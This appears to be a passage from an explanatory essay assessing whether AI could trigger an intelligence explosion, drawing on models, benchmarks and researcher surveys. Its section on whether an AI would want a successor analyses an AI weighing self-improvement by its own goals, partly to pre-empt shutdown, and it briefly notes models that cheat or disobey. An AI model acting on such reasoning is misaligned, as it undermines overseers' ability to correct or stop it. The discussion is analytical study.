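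Experiments also take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates researchers who choose the best available idea with probability β and otherwise choose at random. In this model, a perfect researcher (β = 1) can be at most ten times as fast as an ordinary one (β = 0.1), however rare good ideas are. The perfect researcher finished in 9.4 units of time in a simulated digital field, but needed 902 in a physical field where each test took 100 times as long.

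The limit is ten because Luuk assumes human researchers choose well with probability 0.1. If they choose well only once in a thousand attempts, the limit is a thousand. But the second result holds however clever the researcher is, because choosing the perfect experiment doesn't make it run faster. Luuk accepts that this is less of an obstacle in purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, though training a large model can take months.

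### Can a mind improve its predictions by changing itself?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, looks for limits in the nature of prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. He starts from Bostrom's idea that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises with intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. But if resistance rises too, growth may be only linear. For example, if the growth rate is (2I + 1)/(I + 1), where I is the level of intelligence, the rate is 1.5 when I is 1 and 1.99 when I is 100, but never reaches 2.

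To find out whether resistance would rise, Benthall considers an ideal predictor that starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start with better probabilities, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
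- It can collect better data, but then it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't improve much by rewriting its own software. He thinks people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware, though he doesn't consider his argument decisive.

The limits are real, but he doesn't show that current systems are anywhere near them. A perfect update would have to account for every hypothesis, which is far too much computation for any computer, so practical systems approximate it. A machine could improve for a long time by finding better approximations. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still deadly.

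Benthall's point about starting probabilities is also weaker in practice. Engineers regularly change a learning system's built-in assumptions and keep the changes that work, and a machine could do the same. This is still a way of learning from data, as Benthall could reply, but the data might come from tests that the machine can run on its own computers.

### Learning from its own output

A machine that needs more data could try to produce it itself, but errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a word should appear once in every thousand words, and a model learns from a thousand-word sample that another model generated. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the word. If it doesn't, the new model won't learn the word, and neither will any later models that learn only from its output.

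The same thing happens with numbers. If you draw 100 random values from a bell curve, you can use their average and spread to define a new curve for the next 100 values. Each time you repeat this, the variance, a measure of the spread, shrinks by 1% on average, because a sample tends to vary slightly less around its own average than around the true one. After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance is left on average. Unusual cases disappear first, and they may be the ones a researcher most needs.

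Models can get worse when they are trained on machine-generated data, a problem researchers call model collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that even a tiny share of such data can cause it, and that adding more data then stops helping. They also note that without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning errors and often make their answers worse.

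Outside feedback makes a large difference to self-improvement. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that systems improve more when they have a more reliable way to check their work. Proof checkers are the most reliable, and a model's opinion of its own work is the least. Self-training succeeds in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and gets worse where it can't. In one study they cover, language models' revisions of literary translations mainly improved fluency and style, and did much less for faithfulness to the original.

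AlphaZero learned only from games against itself without suffering model collapse, because the rules of chess determined who had won. An AI that rewrites its own code can similarly test whether the new version runs faster or solves more problems. It has no such test for which research questions are worth asking, and Chen and colleagues report that people still make most of those decisions. Model collapse is therefore a poor argument against an explosion in programming ability, but a better reason to doubt that research judgement would improve at the same rate.

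Zhang and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible change to a system, whether it is an improvement. As with Rice's theorem, this doesn't prevent anyone from testing a particular change. Their more ambitious hypothesis is that a system can't keep improving on its own unless it can form and use an adequate description of itself. They think current models can't do this. They may be right about complete self-modification, but artificial researchers could also improve models by trial and error, as people do now.

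### How short can a generation get?

In the returns model, improvements feed back into research immediately. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls this delay the generation time. Ability can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks fast enough for all the generations together to take a finite time.

The size of each improvement matters little to whether ability becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose that generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and that each multiplies ability A by 2^A. Ability then goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has 620 digits. But the sum of the generation times is infinite, so ability never becomes infinite. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and ability becomes infinite within that time even if the nth generation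 adds only 1/n to it.

Ord thinks generation times almost certainly have a minimum, because training runs and chip factories can't become arbitrarily fast. But software could improve a great deal in an explosion before generations became that short. If each doubling in the model with r = 1.2 needs one generation, and no generation can take less than a month, the software would reach that limit after about eight and a half years, when it was four million times better than at the start. From then on it would double every month.

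He suggests that a real explosion might pass through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, generations get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, growth levels off as the systems approach some limit. This needn't be the highest possible level of intelligence, because the limit could come from silicon chips, neural networks or a lack of training data. Critics like Thorstad are right to expect the last phase, but they would also have to show that it comes early.

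Measurements of today's returns can't settle the question. If ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30% and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year. But this pattern doesn't lead to infinite growth, and it might not continue for another year. Ord says that returns above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 are some evidence against it, but later returns could differ. If the true value is close to the threshold, the measurements are too rough to show which side it is on.

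He adds that progress could be dangerous without being explosive. If AI simply made research ten times faster, the world would get ten years of progress every year.

### Would an AI want a successor?

All these models assume that the machines will try to improve themselves. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) argues that capable machines with goals of their own might have reasons not to. People worry that an advanced AI won't share their goals, and an AI should have the same worry about a more advanced one. Good's solution was to let a selfish machine improve itself instead. In an AI Alignment Forum comment (posted as petersalib), Salib argues that this doesn't remove the danger, because a modified machine might also end up with different goals. It would then want to keep them, so it wouldn't change itself back.

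Yudkowsky and Soares take the opposite view in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on their book's website. They argue that an AI that can improve itself probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

Which side is right depends partly on how reliably an AI can pass on its goals. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 30% of what it wants if it stays as it is, 90% if it builds a successor that shares its goals, and nothing if the successor has other goals. Building the successor is worthwhile if the chance of shared goals is more than one in three. The threshold would be lower for an AI that expected people to shut it down soon, or that feared a rival AI would improve first. An AI that could pass on its goals reliably would have no reason to hold back. Some improvements, such as running the same program on faster computers, also carry little risk.

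The AI must also recognise the danger before it can improve itself. Salib says in a Lawfare podcast interview that recursive self-improvement is less dangerous if machines learn to recognise the risk first. If they learn to improve themselves first, a machine could start the process before it had any reason to stop.

Even a machine that is reluctant to improve itself might not have a choice, because AI companies can assign the research to machines that have no goals of their own or that do what they are told. Salib's argument is strongest for a machine that is already free to refuse.

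## What has been observed so far?

AI systems now beat people at some kinds of intellectual work, including parts of AI research. No system has yet proved better than people at nearly everything that matters, and nobody has measured a self-sustaining explosion. But AI companies hand over far more of their research to AI than they did in 2025, so a version of the feedback loop Good described is now running. The best available estimate suggests the loop is too weak to keep speeding itself up, but the estimate is rough and could be wrong.

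### Three measures of ability

The table compares early and recent results on three widely used measures.

| Measure | Who runs it | Early result | Recent result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A point has no obvious meaning |
| 50% time horizon | METR | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | METR has too few long tasks |
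| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | People can solve everything in it |

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into one index so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Epoch reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The best score has kept rising at close to that pace since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later.

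A steady rise on this index takes rapidly growing resources. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from Epoch's data that doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points. They also cite estimates that each year training runs have used four to five times as much computing power, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. Together these trends are equivalent to a 12- to 15-fold increase in computing power a year, which would add 16 to 18 points. That is slightly more than Epoch observed, so the index's rise can be explained without any additional effect from self-improvement.

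In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by other groups put the recent doubling time at about four months. But METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The best models had reached about that level by the spring of 2026, so this measure can't show any acceleration since then.

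Chollet created ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience. The leading models now score about 98% on the original version, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The third version, released in March 2026, puts the player into an unfamiliar interactive environment. The best score on it was 0.5% at first, 30% in July and 62.7% in September. On the same day as the 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair comparison with other models.

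This is striking progress on a test designed by a prominent sceptic of the intelligence explosion. But people can solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine is far more capable than they are.

Progress on Epoch's index and METR's tasks sped up around 2024, but AI systems that do AI research can't have been the main cause. According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, but over 80% by May 2026. If this increase had already created a strong feedback loop, Epoch's index should have sped up again, but it has barely done so. Some of the effect may not have shown up yet, since a new model takes months to train.

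### Good at optimising, worse at judging

AI systems are already better than people at some research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues summarise results that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models in 2026. The models generally beat people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but they failed most of the complex debugging problems. Anthropic also compared the research decisions of Claude and human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made better decisions than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025.

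Speeding up the training of a small language model is harder to automate than these results suggest. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements. METR estimated that each 1% gain took them about 16 hours and cost about $2,500, and contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, enough to pay for four 1% gains at the estimated human price. According to The Decoder, the models have made only small contributions so far. The test was hard because people had already found so many improvements, but an AI trying to improve current systems faces the same difficulty.

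Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on more open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A second run of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects can't establish a general failure rate, but the evaluations are useful because the judges had already worked on the same questions. The results suggest that an agent can carry out a research project competently without producing research that an expert would accept.

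Machine-checked proofs are strong evidence of superhuman results in parts of mathematics. But if the same systems can't match experts in open-ended research, they don't yet meet Good's definition, which requires surpassing humans in all intellectual activities.

### How much AI research does AI do?

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, people at the company wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. Cunningham and colleagues report that the average Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This doesn't mean they achieved eight times as much, because a program can be longer without being more useful.

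Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude leads with only high-level supervision from people. The share rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made these ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it is weak evidence of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its share instantly and the remaining 74% of the work took as long as before, research would be about 35% faster. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half of the work. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with the work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

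In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A system that needs this help is still useful, but it is far from one that could design its successor alone.

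The newest official account is the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026. It describes a similar division of labour, in which AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI considers it uncertain how far and how fast automation will go.

Published research is also mostly about limited kinds of self-improvement. Chen and colleagues classified the methods in their survey by who approves each change. In nearly all of them, a person still audits the results, even if a computer produces the signal that guides the improvement. Very few systems approve their own changes, and fewer still also rewrite the standard they use to judge those changes. Chen and colleagues caution that AI companies may have more advanced systems they haven't described publicly.

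### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

People use "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. Some count any use of AI to improve AI as recursive self-improvement, and by that definition it is already common. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether there would be "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

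The returns model assumes that software twice as good provides twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with quantities that companies could measure. Progress accelerates if

a × b × c > 1

- a is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so a is 1.
- b is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's index. Nobody has measured this directly.
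- c is the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They estimate that c is about 6.5.

Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each extra point would have to increase research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if its research were 15% more productive with the newer model than with the older one.

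The true figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. There was no conclusive evidence then that AI made engineers faster, and one influential experiment found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. If algorithms became twice as efficient, the index would rise by 4.5 points and research effort by a little under 50%, but research effort would have to double to sustain the same rate of progress.

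Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. Even the 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up the experiments that have to run on scarce computers.

However, 9% is an average, and the recent gains may have been much larger. If Claude made no difference for the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight, each of those last eight would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold.

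The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and everything else unchanged, a rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI said that internal coding agents' share of its research computing had grown 100-fold in six months.

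In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is rough evidence that the loop was too weak on average up to mid-2026, but not that it will stay that way.

Even if the loop became strong enough, the acceleration might be short or narrow. Some improvements are limited. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Other improvements may work only with more computing power, since researchers have found that algorithms improve faster for large training runs than for small ones. AI might also become much better at easily checked work, such as programming and mathematics, without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

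### A warning from 22 researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 28 September 2026) gives a much more alarming assessment. The 22 researchers behind it come from companies, universities and policy groups. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as years of AI progress compressed into months or less, so it would not have to continue forever or even keep accelerating.

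Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI systems. Chan and colleagues' main argument is that once AI can do this work, companies could run the equivalent of millions more researchers. They think preliminary evidence suggests that the resulting feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the bottleneck created by the tasks that are hardest to automate. Exame reports their estimate that, if nothing held the process back, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

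They also say the explosion hasn't begun, although the newest systems are probably approaching the point where it could. So their paper doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the loop's present strength. The disagreement is about what will happen when AI can do nearly all of the work.

The tenfold estimate depends heavily on nothing holding the process back. Chan and colleagues themselves list shortages of data and computing power, models that cheat or disobey instructions, and the three months or more it takes to train a large model. It is hard to see how AI could make a year's progress every five weeks if each new large model took three months to train. Training runs would have to become much shorter, or most of the gains would have to come from improving existing models.

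Other forecasts vary widely. In a small survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

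### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagreed about how to interpret the evidence even before most of the 2026 results. In July 2025 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. According to the workshop's report, some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see only a new kind of software tool.

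For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to and nine from universities. Twenty of the 25 considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, though researchers in 16 interviews mentioned technical constraints that made them doubt explosive growth. They named a shortage of computing power most often, in 11 interviews, and a shortage of data in five.

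Fifteen researchers distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought telling good ideas from bad ones would be the hard part, since AI can already produce many ideas. That matches what Kirgis and colleagues later found. Several researchers also said they would watch for systems that could complete research projects of 40 hours or more. METR's current tasks are too short to show whether any system can do this.

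Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail and regularly discussed these scenarios at work. Some academics worried that colleagues would treat them as cranks if they raised the subject. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and companies that need investors have a reason to exaggerate, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from better information.

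We can't conclude that 80% of AI researchers share the concern about automated research. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only one in seven took part, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviewers also found some participants by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement, and others through an AI safety training programme. One author identified the main themes, and Claude sorted many answers into categories. Field and colleagues make no claim about a consensus, and their interviews are more useful as a record of why informed people disagree.

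### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, makes the most direct case that the record counts against Good. He argues that after sixty years, no machine has shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement. Self-improvement experiments have brought modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. People, not AI models, invented every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that we should be more sceptical of an imminent catastrophe, and he thinks talk of one distracts from the power of a few large technology companies.

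Sixty years without a capability explosion is weaker evidence against one than it sounds. Good predicted what would happen once a machine could surpass people at designing machines, and for nearly all of that time no machine could do any useful AI research. The lack of an explosion in 1985 is therefore almost no evidence against his prediction, though it does count against his guess of 1978.

El Louadi also presents a graph in which AI progress follows a smooth curve with no sign of self-acceleration. He calculated the expected improvement from the growth in computing power, using a known scaling law, rather than plotting the measured performance of successive models. A sudden gain from better algorithms would not appear on such a graph, so its smoothness isn't evidence that no such gain occurred.

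His evidence for diminishing returns has a similar problem. He notes that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025. Over much the same period, the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. A rise from 90% to 93.6% would eliminate more than a third of the remaining mistakes. Epoch's index, which has no such limit, kept rising at about the same rate.

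El Louadi finished his paper in November 2025, before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code or led a quarter of its research, so his description of AI's role in research is now out of date. But he also said that no system keeps improving itself over many generations without people to direct it, and nobody has yet published a counterexample.
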